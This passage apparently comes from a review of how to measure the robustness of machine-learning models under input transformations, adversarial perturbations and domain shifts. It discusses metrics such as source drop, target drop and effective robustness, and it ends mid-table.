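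One difference between the datasets is that most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, while CIFAR-10 pixels are spread across the whole range. The researchers therefore made MNIST more like CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10 more like MNIST. For MNIST they used smoothing, which replaces a pixel with the average of its neighbourhood wherever that average is brighter. For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which turns a pixel value v between 0 and 1 into

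v' = ½ + ½ · sign(2v − 1) · |2v − 1|^(2/p).

At level p = 2 the image stays the same. A pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 at level 8 and 0.91 at level 16. At an infinite level, every pixel becomes 0 or 1. Levels below 2 move the values towards middle grey.

Ding and colleagues trained two networks on each version of the data, one in the standard way and one adversarially. They tested both on that same version, so neither was tested on an unfamiliar kind of image. The last three columns below are for the adversarially trained network.

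| Version | Standard network, accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Predictions unchanged by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 33.6% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 43.6% |
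| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, infinite level | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% |

Under standard training, smoothing lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, and saturation up to level 16 lowered it by 2.1. Accuracy under attack changed much more, falling by 12 points with smoothing and rising by 36 with saturation up to level 16. Beyond level 64, the standard network's accuracy also fell sharply, probably because the images had lost information.

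The last column gives worst-case relative robustness, which the paper calls "robustness with respect to predictions". Ding and colleagues reported it to find out whether low accuracy under attack came from mistakes on unaltered images or from predictions that an attacker could change.

The last column minus the one before it gives the share of images that are stably wrong under attack. On the original CIFAR-10, this share is only 0.4%, while the attack changed 56.4% of predictions. The network's mistakes on unaltered images (14.6% of them) therefore cannot explain most of the failures. At level 16, the attack changed 1.6% of predictions, and 19.0% of images were stably wrong. Almost all the remaining failures were mistakes the network had already made without an attack.

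We can't tell from this measure whether the images or the network caused the instability, because another network might have been stable on the same images. Each version also has its own newly trained network, so the rise from 43.6% to 98.4% comes from the data and training together. The figures are upper limits because they come from a single attack program. A stable prediction can still be based on too little information. At the infinite level, 99.2% of predictions survived the attack, but even the standard network was right only 80.3% of the time.

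Comparing the two kinds of training helps show whether a loss comes from the transformation or from the model. At level 16, the standard network classified 92.9% of unaltered images correctly, and the adversarially trained one classified 79.9%. The standard network's score shows that the images contain enough information for 92.9% accuracy, so the 13-point gap comes from the training method.

Ding and colleagues also explain why accuracy without an attack can stay the same while accuracy under attack changes. If a transformation is reversible, an ideal classifier can undo it first and lose no accuracy. But an attacker changes the input after it has been transformed, and undoing the transformation may magnify a small change.

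In their example, the inputs are points spread evenly through a cube with d dimensions. The label depends on whether the first coordinate is above ½, and an attacker can move every coordinate by up to ε. The attacker succeeds on points within ε of the boundary, which are a share 2ε of the total. A reversible rearrangement can make the label depend on whether the sum of all coordinates is above d/2. The attacker can now push all the coordinates in the same direction, and succeeds on a share of at least

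1 − 1/(4dε²).

When d = 3,072 (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image) and ε = 8/255, the share of vulnerable points rises from 6% to at least 91%. Without an attack, an ideal classifier makes no mistakes in either case.

The results for black-and-white images are easy to explain, because if every pixel is 0 or 1 and an attacker can change it by at most 0.3, rounding restores the original image exactly. For the less extreme versions, the researchers tested two explanations and found neither sufficient. Pixel values near 0 or 1 leave an attacker less room, because values cannot go outside that range. But letting the attack leave the range hardly changed accuracy, which was 78.1% either way at level 8. Saturation also moves images of different classes farther apart, but accuracy under attack still differed after the researchers rescaled the original and black-and-white versions of MNIST to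 match the distance between classes in a smoothed version. It was 91.3% for the smoothed version, 94.6% for the rescaled original and 98.6% for the rescaled black-and-white one.

Results on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, show the same kind of crossing as A and B under T2. Standard training gave 92.7% accuracy on the pictures and 88.3% on their outlines. After adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 65.3% on the pictures and 86.6% on the outlines. Which version is harder to classify therefore depends on whether there is an attacker.

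### What people can still recognise

Several controls look for a person or model that does better on the transformed inputs, because the best known score limits how much of a loss can come from destroyed information. If people can recognise a distorted image, the information needed to recognise it must have survived. In the LAION-C tests, Li and colleagues found that people beat every model on the strongest version of a distortion that rebuilds the image from bent vertical lines, so missing information cannot explain why the models did worse than people there.

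People's failure on a distorted image is weak evidence that no model could succeed on it. When the distortion covered the photograph with stickers or geometric shapes, or altered its brightness in a checkerboard pattern, the best model did far better than the best person.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use human accuracy to put different distortions on a common scale. They object to using a reference model for this purpose, as the relative corruption error does with AlexNet, because the scale then reflects the peculiarities of one network. Their score is

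Δ = (mean log-odds on distorted images − mean log-odds on undistorted images) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the log-odds on undistorted images. For example, if the mean log-odds correspond to 94% accuracy on undistorted images and 80% on distorted ones, and s is 0.5, the score is −2.7.

People scored significantly above chance on 54 of the 65 combinations of distortion and strength. Xu and colleagues exclude the hardest group, where people were at chance, from their comparison of human and model errors. Under moderate distortion in the remaining groups, convolutional networks (which scan an image with small filters) made more human-like errors than vision transformers (which relate patches across the whole image). Under strong distortion, the transformers' errors were more human-like.

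Human scores also depend on how the experiment was run. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that in the data Xu and colleagues used, people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to interrupt further visual processing. Li and colleagues gave participants 2.5 seconds. The same distortion could seem more destructive with the shorter exposure.

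Human accuracy is not always a stable standard either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing one word in an everyday reasoning problem could alter the accuracy of both people and language models. If people also become less accurate, we cannot tell from their score whether the problem became harder or whether people and models share a weakness.

### Another network as the reference

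*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* uses a reference network instead of a person to define which changes should not matter. For each image x, a search program starts with random pixels and adjusts them until the reference network's representation of the new image, x', nearly matches its representation of x. The tester then measures how similar a second network's representations of x and x' are. The resulting score, called STIR, is near 1 if they are also closely similar. Computing it requires no true labels.

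The researchers trained two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting values. When each network was used as the reference for the other, the scores were only 0.61 and 0.56. Two adversarially trained networks scored 0.93 and 0.94.

When the researchers paired a standard network with an adversarially trained one, the result depended on which was the reference. The standard network scored 0.51 with the adversarially trained network as the reference, and the adversarially trained network scored 0.41 when the roles were reversed. In the second case, the two networks gave the same label to only 14% of the x' images. This is poor evidence against the adversarially trained network, because the standard network may be insensitive to differences that matter. The researchers suggest that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to a better set of changes.

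A low score can thus come from a bad reference, and a high score from a constant network. The score also depends on how x' is chosen. When x' was also chosen to make the second network's representations as different as possible, every pair of networks scored below 0.1, including the two adversarially trained ones. STIR is better suited to a narrower question, such as whether an updated model is still unaffected by the changes that didn't affect its predecessor.

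### Retraining on transformed inputs

Retraining a model on the transformed inputs tests more directly whether information survives. In the retraining check mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues recovered much more of the loss for some distortions than for others. Their model's accuracy on undistorted images was 99.8%. The last column below is the gain from retraining divided by the original loss.

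| Distortion | Before retraining | After retraining | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 90% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 87% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 83% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 72% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 65% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 57% |

The recovered part of the loss cannot be due to missing information. The remaining loss may be due to it, but a better model or more training might recover some of that too. With stickers, for example, missing information explains at most 32 of the 75 percentage points lost.

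However, a retrained model's success shows only that something in the images predicts the label, and a doctor might not accept that pattern as evidence. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that networks trained only on nonrobust features, which are patterns that tiny changes to the pixels can disrupt, still classified medical images well above chance.

A retrained network is also a different model, and its success may be limited to the distortion it was trained on. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), networks trained on a single distortion did much better than people on that distortion, but a network trained on one kind of random noise was close to chance on another. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) combines the human and retraining controls by comparing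 people, standard networks and distortion-trained networks on the same altered photographs.

Researchers can also retrain only a model's last step. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested models on pictures of objects broken into fragments, first with their usual outputs and then with a new decoder fitted to their internal representations. If the new decoder succeeds where the usual output fails, the model kept the information but its final step did not use it properly.

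*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) applies a similar control to language models. It tests probes, which are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer is correct. The probes worked less well on data from a source they weren't trained on, especially for long answers. Probes trained separately on each source still performed well, so the information was present in both, but the pattern of activity that went with a correct answer differed between them. Training separate probes doesn't require matched pairs, so this control also works for a domain shift.

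### Several versions of one transformation

Part of a loss may come from how the tester carried out the transformation. A language model, a translation program, algebra software or a person can restate a mathematics problem, and each will leave different traces in the text. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, show how much this can matter. They trained versions of a search model to find a restated problem in a large collection. One version learned from pairs that algebra software verified, and another from pairs that a language model wrote with the prompt the benchmark's creators used. The score is the share of searches in which a correct match came first.

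| How the test pairs arose | Untrained | Trained on algebra pairs | Trained on language-model pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, easy | 8.3% | 17.1% | 62.4% |
| Language model, medium | 1.8% | 3.1% | 8.8% |
| Official versions in two languages | 84.7% | 56.5% | 66.3% |
| Official reprints in one language | 62.4% | 51.3% | 46.3% |

The model trained on algebra pairs did best on pairs built with algebra software. So each trained model did best on restatements made the same way as its training data, while the untrained model did best on versions published by people. The two-language test may partly measure the effect of training only on English, but the untrained model also did best on reprints in a single language. Someone who tested with only one kind of restatement would have measured how well each model fitted that kind, and could have mistaken this for a general ability to recognise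 equivalent problems.

The medium row also gives a real example of dependence on scale. The model trained on language-model pairs leads the one trained on algebra pairs by 5.7 percentage points on the medium test and by 9.7 points on the two-language versions. In log-odds, the leads are 1.10 and 0.41, so the lead is larger on the medium test. On the easy test, the model trained on language-model pairs has a larger lead than on the two-language versions by either measure.

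### Matching on clean accuracy

Models A and B were hard to compare under T1 partly because they started from different accuracies. If both had started at 90%, and A had fallen to 80% and B to 70%, B would have lost more on every scale. This is a good reason to compare models with similar accuracy on the original inputs, as Tibo and colleagues did.

When similar models are not available, a researcher can adjust for accuracy statistically. *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (2026) fits a straight line that predicts a network's robustness to changes in image size from its accuracy on ordinary images. It then checks whether the network's size or type of design improves the prediction. This method assumes that the relationship is straight on the chosen measurement scale, and a relationship that is straight in percentage points will generally be curved in log-odds.

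Adjustment can also hide the weakness a researcher wants to measure. If some of the original photographs are already blurred, a model that handles blur badly will have lower accuracy on the originals. Adjusting for that accuracy then removes part of the model's sensitivity to blur from the comparison.

Even models with equal accuracy may be right on different inputs. A tester can account for this by comparing the models only on inputs that both classified correctly before the change. Both then start at 100% accuracy, and relative and absolute robustness agree if the transformation preserves labels. But these inputs are probably easier than average, and the comparison omits mistakes that the transformation corrects and wrong answers that it leaves unchanged.

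## Is the model less robust, or is the new domain harder?

If a model scores lower in a new domain, it may have transferred badly, or the new domain may be harder for every model. Two natural domains, such as book reviews and software reviews, usually have no matched pairs of inputs, so researchers compare label error on two separate test sets. They also have to choose a reference point for the score in the new domain, which can be the model's score in its original domain, the score of a model trained in the new domain, or the score predicted from the results of many other models.

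### Source drop and target drop

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) defines a drop for each of the first two reference points. The source drop is a model's accuracy in its training domain minus its accuracy in the new domain. The target drop is the accuracy of a model trained in the new domain minus that of the transferred model, both tested in the new domain.

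Suppose a classifier trained on book reviews is 90% accurate on book reviews and 70% accurate on software reviews. A second classifier of the same design, trained on software reviews, is 75% accurate on them. The source drop is 20 percentage points and the target drop is 5. The other 15 points are the difference between the two in-domain scores, 90% and 75%. In general,

source drop = target drop + (in-domain score at home − in-domain score in the new domain).

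Training a replacement on software reviews would recover only 5 of the 20 points in the source drop, so the classifier transfers better than that drop alone suggests.

Either drop can be negative. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary domains, with in-domain scores of 90 for A, 80 for B and 70 for C.

| Shift | Score at home | Score after transfer | Score of model trained in new domain | Source drop | Target drop | Their name for the case |
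|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 | Classic |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 | Observed |
| B to A | 80 | 95 | 90 | −15 | −5 | No challenge |
| B to C | 80 | 65 | 70 | 15 | 5 | Classic |
| C to A | 70 | 80 | 90 | −10 | 10 | Unobserved |
| C to B | 70 | 75 | 80 | −5 | 5 | Unobserved |

In the shift from C to A, the model's score rises by 10 points, so its users would see no problem, but it still scores 10 points lower than a model trained in A. A negative target drop is more surprising, because training in the new domain ought to help. The paper explains it with an example from mathematics, in which a model trained on elementary problems may solve the easiest graduate-level ones, while a model trained only on graduate-level problems may fail to learn even the basics because the problems are too hard.

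Over all six shifts, the two drops have the same average, 2.5 points, because each domain is the source as often as it is the target. Over the three shifts to a harder domain, the source drop averages 15 points and the target drop averages 1.7. Researchers often test language models on challenge sets, which are collections of deliberately difficult examples. Calderon and colleagues argue that reporting only the source drop on such sets exaggerates how badly models transfer.

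### Results on seven language tasks

The study covered 21 models, seven tasks with five or six domains each, and more than 14,000 domain shifts. The researchers fine-tuned twelve of the models, training them further on labelled examples from one domain. The other nine were few-shot models, large language models given a few solved examples in the prompt. For these, a shift means that the solved examples come from a different domain than the test question.

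For each task, the table compares the best fine-tuned model with GPT-4 in three domains. Scores are out of 100. The first four tasks use F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The last three use similarity to a reference text.

| Task | Fine-tuned: average at home, after transfer | Worst source drop, worst target drop | GPT-4: average at home, after transfer | Worst source drop, worst target drop |
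|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 95.5, 91.7 | 9.6, 10.2 | 95.2, 94.7 | 11.0, 2.0 |
| Logical inference between sentences | 91.0, 89.0 | 5.5, 3.1 | 87.0, 86.0 | 6.4, 3.9 |
| Sentiment about single aspects | 74.4, 47.2 | 35.3, 32.4 | 51.0, 47.9 | 28.9, 6.9 |
| Question answering | 83.7, 83.5 | 3.1, 2.0 | 71.0, 71.1 | 6.0, 0.8 |
| Question writing | 77.7, 77.5 | 4.3, 0.4 | 76.0, 75.8 | 3.5, 0.5 |
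| Summarization | 63.2, 62.0 | 3.5, 1.7 | 64.1, 64.0 | 2.5, 0.6 |
| Title writing | 65.1, 63.2 | 6.8, 5.1 | 58.0, 57.9 | 1.5, 0.4 |

Average losses were small except in the third task, where a model has to find each aspect that a reviewer mentions, such as a laptop's battery, and judge the reviewer's opinion of it. GPT-4's source drop in that task reached 28.9 points, but its target drop never exceeded 6.9. At least 22 of the 28.9 points therefore came from the difference between the in-domain scores, which suggests that the new domain was harder. The fine-tuned model had a target drop of 32.4 points on at least one shift, which a harder domain cannot explain.

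GPT-4's small target drops show that it matters little where the solved examples come from. The comparison can't show whether GPT-4 can handle a domain absent from its original training data, because both scores come from the same trained model. A small drop also doesn't guarantee a high score. On aspects, GPT-4 lost far less than the fine-tuned model but scored less than a point higher after transfer.

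For fine-tuned models, both drops were positive in more than half of the shifts in most tasks, so poor transfer was common. But the source drop mostly followed the difference between in-domain scores. Among few-shot models, that difference accounted for 71% to 99% of the variation in source drops and 25% to 55% of the variation in target drops, depending on the task. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because each drop shares a term with the difference. The percentages for the two drops would be equal if the score after transfer followed both in-domain scores equally closely. It followed the new domain's score more closely, so Calderon and colleagues prefer the target drop when only one drop is available.

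Studies that average over new domains can have the same problem. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that image models fine-tuned on photographs scored 64% in other domains, while those fine-tuned on infographics scored 73%. If each model was tested on the domains it had not trained on, the models trained on infographics were tested on photographs, which may be easier, while those trained on photographs were not. In that case, the 9-point difference is weak evidence that infographics are better training data.

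### What the target drop assumes

The model trained in the new domain has to be comparable with the transferred one. Calderon and colleagues gave every domain within a task the same amount of labelled training data. Suppose the software classifier in the first example had few training reviews and would have reached 85% instead of 75% with as many as the book classifier. The target drop would then be 15 points and the difference between the in-domain scores 5, which would reverse the diagnosis. Measuring the target drop also requires enough labels to train a model in the new domain, which many users who worry about transfer do not have.

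Labels have to mean the same thing in both domains. If three stars count as positive for books but negative for software, a classifier trained on software reviews will learn a rule that one transferred from book reviews will not. The target drop will then include the effect of the changed definition as well as any poor transfer. Differences in labeling may have affected the results above. Calderon and colleagues tried to restrict their study to changes of topic, but the two tasks with the largest target drops, both on sentiment, are also the two that combine separately collected datasets.

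Class balance can also distort the source drop. Suppose a detector flags 90% of fake articles and 10% of genuine ones. Its F1 is 0.90 if half of the articles are fake and 0.64 if a tenth are, although its accuracy is 90% in both cases. This affects the target drop less because both of its scores come from the same test set.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audited a widely used collection of fake and genuine news, adjusting scores for class balance. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, did better than a simple linear model on a random split of the articles but worse on articles about new topics, where its adjusted F1 was 0.69 and the linear model's was 0.94. Because the scores were adjusted, class balance does not explain the change in ranking. DistilBERT had probably learned more of the collection's topic-specific shortcuts. It lost almost nothing on articles from a different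 period, where its F1 was 0.99, so a model can transfer well across one kind of shift and badly across another.

### Other models as the reference point

Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures how much more accurate a model is in the new domain than its accuracy in the original domain predicts. The prediction is based on the results of many existing models, none of which needs to be trained in the new domain. A harder domain lowers the prediction for every model, so a model scores well only if it does better than expected.

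The prediction comes from a straight line fitted to log-odds. If x is a model's accuracy at home and β(x) is its predicted accuracy under the shift, then

log-odds of β(x) = w · (log-odds of x) + b,

where w and b are the slope and intercept that best fit the chosen models. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy under the shift minus β(x).

For example, Taori and colleagues describe one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose the fitted line implies that the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. The first model's odds should fall from 4 to 2, or 66.7% accuracy, so its effective robustness is 8.3 percentage points. The second model's odds should fall from 9 to 4.5, or 81.8% accuracy, so its effective robustness is −5.8 points, although it is still slightly more accurate than the first in the new domain.

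The researchers collected 204 ImageNet classifiers and tested them under 213 conditions. They fitted the lines to 78 standard models, which were trained only on ImageNet with no special steps to improve robustness. Accuracy on ImageNet explained almost all of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and most of it on ObjectNet (0.95), a set of everyday objects in varied scenes. The fit was looser (0.83) for a set of video frames whose categories did not match ImageNet's well.

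When models' points fall close to a line, the new domain may be harder or the models may share a weakness, as with equal losses under a transformation. Some evidence suggests a shared weakness on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports a typical loss of 12 percentage points for ImageNet models. A model with zero effective robustness can therefore still lose accuracy that a person would keep.

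Few models were above the line. The clearest exceptions among accurate models were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains, and three of them had effective robustness between 1.1 and 2.1 points. More data did not always help, as a model trained on 300 million images had effective robustness of −0.23. Robustness to synthetic changes such as noise and blur at most weakly predicted robustness to natural shifts, and most techniques meant to improve robustness did not improve robustness to natural shifts.

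Effective robustness can also rise while accuracy falls. One test on a set of video frames scored each model on the frame it did worst on near each original. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on this test, but they were on average 8.5 points less accurate on it than comparable models without that training.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

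Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data. They mainly studied models pretrained on large image collections and then fine-tuned on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Effective robustness rose and then fell, even though accuracy was still increasing on both the original and the shifted test data. Models trained from random weights never had much effective robustness, so incomplete training alone does not produce it.

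Effective robustness can decline while the model keeps improving. Suppose again that the line halves the odds of a correct prediction between the original domain and the new one. Midway through fine-tuning, a model has 70% accuracy in the original domain and 60% in the new one, where the line predicts 53.8%. At the end, it has 85% and 74%, and the line predicts 73.9%. Its accuracy in the new domain has risen by 14 points, while its effective robustness has fallen from 6.2 points to 0.1. The later version is still the better choice for use in the new domain.

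Larger and more varied pretraining data raised the peak, as did harder fine-tuning examples. At the peak, the models correctly classified 10% of the images that every other model in the comparison got wrong, so their advantage came partly from which images they could classify.

The size of the decline depended on the shift. One large model lost all its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. None of the remedies Andreassen and colleagues tried preserved high effective robustness at high accuracy. They note in the published version of 2022 that later work had succeeded for one family of models by averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning.

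### Where is home for a model trained on the web?

That family was CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. It learns from captioned images on the web and can classify photographs without training on ImageNet's labels. CLIP was far above the line for ImageNet models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* attributes this to the source of the training data, since changing only the amount of data changes accuracy without moving a model off its line. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) then compared six sources of captioned images and found that none was best on every shift. Images from Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and those from RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet.

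When models have different training data, no single test set can serve as the home test set for all of them. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. On ImageNetV2, the YFCC models looked more robust when the home test set was ImageNet, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was drawn from YFCC. Each group looked more robust when its home score came from unfamiliar data, because a lower home score lowers the ImageNetV2 accuracy that a model must exceed to count as robust.

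Shi and colleagues address this problem by predicting accuracy under the shift from two home scores, one for each source of training data, which replaces the fitted line with a plane. For models trained on LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero. Those models were among those used to fit the plane, which pulls their average towards zero. But the average also fell from 22.6 points to 1.3 for publicly available LAION models not used in the fit. The method works only if the training data is known, which rules out many commercial models.

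A more direct test is to remove the supposedly new domain from the training data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 7.9% of the images in a version of LAION without near-duplicates were renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They then trained CLIP models on datasets that each had 57 million images but differed in content. The table gives the models' accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images outside the intended domain.

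| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The first two rows give something close to a target drop. A model that has never trained on renditions scores 23 points lower on them than one that has, although the two do about equally well on natural images. Most of CLIP's apparent robustness to drawings therefore came from training on drawings. The models were small by current standards, but the ratio of accuracy with renditions in the training data to accuracy without them hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

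### Does the line still hold?

In 2025, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, in *LLMs on the Line*, found a similar regularity in language models. They compared losses, which measure how little probability a model gives to the correct text, across more than 6,000 saved versions of models. If L1 and L2 are a model's losses on two datasets, then approximately

L2 = K · (L1 − E1)^κ + E2,

where E1 and E2 are the lowest losses that models with that training data can reach, and K and κ are fitted numbers. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Changing the model's size hardly moved it, and neither did replacing the Llama design with Mamba, which works very differently. A curve fitted to models with one kind of training data is therefore a poor baseline for models with another. A good fit also doesn't imply correct answers: the formula described Mamba's loss well on a set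 of science questions where its accuracy never rose above chance.

Adjusting for performance in the source domain also still matters. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing changes, found that larger models lost less accuracy, but model size no longer explained the difference once the researchers controlled for accuracy in the source domain. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that, among models that make predictions from tables of data, those pretrained on real tables tended to score higher under a shift. Their source drops were no smaller, however, so they were not more robust by that measure.

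Other recent work questions what a good fit means. A model may rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps in the training domain but fails in others. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier that takes any animal on green grass for a cow, because its training photographs showed cows in pastures and camels in deserts. Models that rely more on the background would be more accurate in the training domain and less accurate on photographs of camels in pastures, so the line fitted across models should slope downwards. The usual test sets show an upward slope, which some researchers took as a sign that such patterns rarely matter. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead that those test sets lack the shifts that would make such patterns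 harmful.

Harmful cases can also be present but outnumbered. Suppose 60% of a shifted test set is ordinary photographs and 40% is photographs of animals on misleading backgrounds.

| Model | Accuracy at home | Ordinary photographs | Misleading backgrounds | Whole shifted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 70% | 50% | 62% |
| Second | 90% | 85% | 40% | 67% |

The second model is better in the original domain and on the shifted set as a whole, but 10 points worse on misleading backgrounds. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that searches widely used test sets for groups with this kind of reversal. In some groups, which could include more than half of the shifted set, higher accuracy in the original domain predicted lower accuracy under the shift. A search through many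 examples can find some groups like this by chance, but the finding is more credible because the images in a group had recognisable content in common.

Errors in the training labels can also reverse the slope. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can make accuracy in the original domain negatively correlated with accuracy under a shift. They prove this for linear classifiers and demonstrate it in experiments on real data. To fit the wrong labels, a model has to use the irrelevant features. This may reduce accuracy only slightly in the original domain, but it causes errors when those features change in a new one.

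## Does robustness learned in one domain carry over to another?

A model that has learned to withstand a transformation in one domain usually keeps some of that robustness on new classes and new data, although the amount varies widely. Robustness to one transformation often gives little protection against others, and can make a model more vulnerable to them. Robust training can also make a model a better starting point for new tasks, but the evidence comes from models that researchers retrained on each task.

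Whether robustness carries over is really three separate questions. A hospital that trains an X-ray classifier to ignore image noise may ask whether the classifier will also ignore noise in another hospital's scans, or whether it will withstand blur. If the hospital wants to adapt the classifier to a new disease, it may care only about accuracy on ordinary scans. Most studies of each question measure label error, so readers have to infer relative robustness from accuracy figures.

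### New classes and new data

Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, used artificial images so that they could control every change. They pasted photographs of objects onto nature scenes and applied 18 transformations, such as rotation, blur and changes of colour. Each network learned to recognise objects under one of these transformations. The researchers then measured how far a transformation moved the network's representation of an image:

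sensitivity = (average distance between two images that differ only in the transformation) / (average distance between any two images).

A score of 0 means the transformation has no effect on the representation, and a score near 1 means it has about as much effect as swapping the image for another one. Lower scores in the table are better. Like relative robustness, the score uses no true labels, but it does not count changed predictions.

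| Test images | Trained on the tested transformation | Trained on another transformation | Trained without transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same objects as in training | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Random patterns | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

Stability carried over almost completely to new objects, but less to real photographs. Training on the tested transformation lowered sensitivity by 0.25 on familiar objects, compared with training without transformations, but by only 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and 0.10 on CIFAR-100. Speicher and colleagues conclude that networks preserve a medium to high degree of stability. That seems generous for the photographs, where even a network that had never trained on the transformation had a sensitivity of about 0.45. Networks trained on patterns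 of random pixels were nearly as stable on the photographs (0.39 and 0.36), so this stability does not depend on having learned about real objects.

A network can also be accurate on transformed images without representing them stably. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, trained networks on photographs of 388 people and on ImageNet, but transformed the training images of only some categories. When they transformed very few categories, accuracy on transformed test images from those categories was close to 100%, apparently because the networks used the transformation itself to identify the category. If only a few people appear blurred in the training photographs, blur almost identifies the person. The networks mostly misclassified transformed images from other categories as belonging to those few.

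As the researchers transformed images from more categories, accuracy on transformed images from the remaining categories rose. For colour changes, transforming images from a few categories was enough. Blur required more categories, and accuracy on images rotated by 90 or 180 degrees rose by only a few percentage points.

Zaidi and colleagues also measured how stable each neuron's activity was. If a is its activity on the original image and a' its activity on the transformed one, the score is

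1 − |a' − a| / (a' + a).

A neuron whose activity falls from 0.8 to 0.6 scores 0.86, and one whose activity falls from 0.8 to zero scores 0. The score includes only images that activate the neuron, because a neuron that never activates is perfectly stable but useless.

Networks could be accurate without stable neurons on categories that were transformed in training. On the other categories, accuracy correlated with stability. Zaidi and colleagues consider this strong evidence that stable representations produce robustness when many categories are transformed in training. But the correlation does not establish the cause, because transforming more categories also makes the training data more varied, which could raise both stability and accuracy. The study measured label error and neural activity, but did not report how often predictions changed.

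### Attacks in a new domain

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022), Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues asked whether the effects of adversarial training carry over to a domain the model has never trained on. For example, a network might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then be tested on sketches without retraining. The attacker could change each pixel's value by up to 2/255.

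The experiments used two kinds of adversarial training. One penalises wrong labels on both ordinary and attacked images. The other, TRADES, penalises wrong labels on ordinary images and any difference between the network's outputs on an image and its attacked copy. The second penalty uses no true labels, so TRADES trains partly for relative robustness. TRADES gave higher accuracy than the other method under the main attack on all four datasets, in both the original and the new domains, but usually lower accuracy without an attack.

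The study measured only label error, but its results also partly show how often predictions change. An attacker who may leave an image unaltered cannot raise accuracy, so dividing accuracy under attack by accuracy without an attack gives the share of correct predictions that survive. The table shows this share for networks trained with TRADES.

| Dataset | Original domains: accuracy without and under attack | Correct predictions that survive | New domain: accuracy without and under attack | Correct predictions that survive |
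|---|---|---|---|---|
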